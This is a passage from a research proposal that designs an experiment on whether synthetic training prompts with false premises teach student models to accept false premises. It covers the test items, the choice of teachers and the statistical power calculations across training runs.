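Annotators sometimes disagree because the premise itself is disputed or unclear. Yu and colleagues examined 44 errors by people who judged CREPE questions without seeing the top comment. Ten arose because websites contradicted each other, and 15 because the wording was ambiguous or it was unclear whether the asker had assumed anything. Annotators therefore need to be able to label a premise true, false, contestable or unclear. To call a premise contestable, they would cite reliable sources on both sides or show that the evidence is too weak to decide.

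The main experiment would exclude prompts with contestable premises. Those prompts would form a separate pair of training sets, one with the teacher's own replies and one with replies that describe the dispute. The mixed claims collected by Sathyanathan and colleagues could be used to test models trained on that pair, since a good reply to a mixed claim neither simply agrees nor simply disagrees.

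### Testing the students

Each test item would start from a pair of similar facts and have four versions:

| Wording | True premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Which antibiotic clears up strep throat fastest? | Which antibiotic clears up flu fastest? |
| Complicated | Plan a week of recovery from strep throat, covering meals, rest and the antibiotic that clears it up fastest. | Plan a week of recovery from flu, covering meals, rest and the antibiotic that clears it up fastest. |

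The true versions test for over-correction, and the two wordings test whether a habit extends beyond prompts like those in training. A program can produce such pairs by swapping names, but the mistakes may be too easy to spot, so people should write or select plausible ones. For example, one dataset that Wang and colleagues used includes a question about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The laboratory should also check that a simple classifier can't separate true from false versions by vocabulary, as Wagner's could on SelfAware.

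To rule out ignorance, the laboratory would ask the original model about each fact directly, several times, and keep only the facts it reliably gets right. An open question such as "Which bees in a hive collect nectar?" works better than asking whether the loaded question is sound. When Wagner asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge soundness, it gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and still gave those with false premises 0.84. The laboratory has to select the facts before fine-tuning, because keeping whatever each student still knew afterwards would mean comparing students on different questions. Repeating the direct questions after training would show which students had forgotten the facts.

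Some subjects, such as medicine, should appear only in the test. CREPE's test set, which has 751 real questions with false premises, could be used to test transfer, though its questions come from Reddit rather than chatbot conversations. Collecting about as many from chatbot conversations would mean labelling about 6,000 questions, if 13% have false premises as in Wang and colleagues' sample. A few Evolved and Repaired students should also go through identical preference training and reinforcement learning and then be tested again, because these later stages might remove the habit of accepting false premises.

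A judge model would sort the replies without knowing which student wrote them. It should count replies that sidestep the premise separately, since judges treat them differently. Wang and colleagues' rubric gives them the lowest score. To validate their judge, they tested whether its scores were about as close to the average of two people's scores as a third person's were. The judge passed this test with each of three people as the third person, on about 70 replies to each kind of question.

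### Teachers, filters and doses

Five more training sets would help explain a difference between the main four. Two would repeat the Evolved and Repaired sets with another teacher. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 would make a useful pair of teachers, since DeepSeek V3.2 clearly pushed back on 13% of BullshitBench's questions and Qwen 3.5 on 78%. A third would repeat the Evolved set without the rule that deletes short replies containing "sorry".

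The other two would vary the share of flawed prompts. In the labelling example, people would confirm up to 570 false premises, enough for 10% of a main training set of 5,000 prompts. That is more than the 3% assumed for the pipeline, so the laboratory would also train on versions of the Evolved set with 3% and 1%. The Repaired set would serve as the 0% version. If the false premises have an effect, it should grow with their share, although it could be too small to measure at 1%.

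### How many questions?

The number of test questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, for a test with 80% power at the 5% significance level, comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the difference and V is the variance of the difference between two students' scores on a question. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. If the students answer separate sets of questions and accept false premises at rates p₁ and p₂, then

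V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

Detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 questions per arm (V = 0.4875), while detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385. Planning for the smaller rise is safer. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting replies had much less effect when the examples were chosen at random than when they were selected for their influence, and a pipeline doesn't select its flawed prompts for influence.

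Giving both students the same questions reduces the number needed, because both will reject some of the premises and both will accept some others. Suppose that both students accept 30% of the premises, only the Evolved student accepts another 15%, and only the Repaired student accepts another 10%. Their rates are still 45% and 40%, but they differ on only a quarter of the questions. V falls to 0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475, and about 780 questions are enough. The software library *evalci* (2026) can run such calculations for questions whose results are correlated.

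The four versions of a test item aren't independent questions. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping. The laboratory therefore needs 780 separate items with false premises, however many versions of each it writes.

### Why more questions can't replace more training runs

Two models trained on identical data can behave differently because the random seed (the number that starts the random choices, unrelated to seed prompts) changes details such as the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. They got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a larger spread than any effect of data or method they had measured. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points,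 with 90% power would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

A single run can also suggest a trend that isn't there. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error rate with one random seed seemed to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew. With three new random seeds, the average was about 4% at every training set size.

Other training methods vary less. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations in accuracy of 0.1 points over three runs of one method and 1.6 points over four runs of another. It is hard to guess how much premise acceptance would vary between runs. In the Greek experiment, all three runs produced reasoning entirely in Greek, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. A pilot with about five runs of one arm would give a first estimate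 of this variation.

Let τ be the standard deviation between runs, m the number of runs per arm and n the number of test items. The standard error of the difference between two arms is roughly

√(2τ²/m + V/n)

More test items shrink only the second term. With an assumed τ of 3 points and the V of 0.2475 from above, these are the smallest differences that the experiment could detect with 80% power:

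| Runs per arm | 780 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 12.3 points | 12.0 points |
| 5 | 7.3 points | 6.2 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 4.9 points | 4.0 points |

With one run per arm, the laboratory could not reliably detect a 5-point effect even with 10,000 items, and it could not estimate τ at all. Sampling several replies to each question wouldn't solve the problem, because it averages out the randomness in a student's replies but not the differences between students. Ten runs per arm and 2,000 items would be about enough, for a total of 90 short training runs across the nine sets.

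*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models, which can compare many arms at once while accounting for groups of related questions. The analysis in this experiment would also have to account for differences between training runs. Because a few of the many possible comparisons will look significant by chance, the laboratory should name its main comparison before training, preferably Evolved against Repaired on false premises from new subjects. It should also decide in advance when during training it will test, because some of the effects that Luo and colleagues measured faded as training went on and others grew.

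### Reading the results

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Evolved students accept more false premises than Repaired ones, including in users' questions, and the gap grows with the share of flawed prompts | The claim is right for this pipeline and teacher, provided that the audits confirm the first two links. |
| The gap appears only with complicated wording | Students learn the habit, but it does not transfer. |
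| Evolved and Repaired students hardly differ | The claim is wrong for this pipeline and teacher, if the margin of error is small. |
| Evolved students accept fewer false premises than Repaired ones | Flawed prompts make students more cautious, probably because the teacher corrected many of them. |
| Changing the teacher changes acceptance equally in Evolved and Repaired students | The teacher explanation is right. |
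| The gap appears only with the more accommodating teacher | Flawed prompts do harm when the teacher goes along with them. |
| Corrected students accept fewer than Repaired ones, without more false alarms | Students need examples of objections, and deleting flawed prompts would waste them. |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, changing the teacher might shift acceptance of false premises in every arm while a smaller gap remained between Evolved and Repaired students. Both explanations would then be partly right, and comparing the sizes of the two effects would show which matters more.

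If Evolved students accept more false premises than Repaired ones, their false alarms and answers to the direct questions would show whether they had learned a habit of accepting premises or had forgotten facts.

The Seed students matter most to a developer deciding whether to complicate prompts at all. If harder prompts improve a model in other ways, Evolved students might accept more false premises than Repaired ones but fewer than Seed ones. The claim would then be right, but the developer would do better to repair the complicated prompts than to go back to simple ones.

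A null result would not rule out a small effect. With ten runs per arm, 2,000 items and a τ of 3 points, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points either way. If the Evolved and Repaired students had identical acceptance rates, the laboratory could rule out a 5-point rise but not a 2-point one. The real effect might be no larger than 2 points at a typical pipeline's share of flawed prompts.
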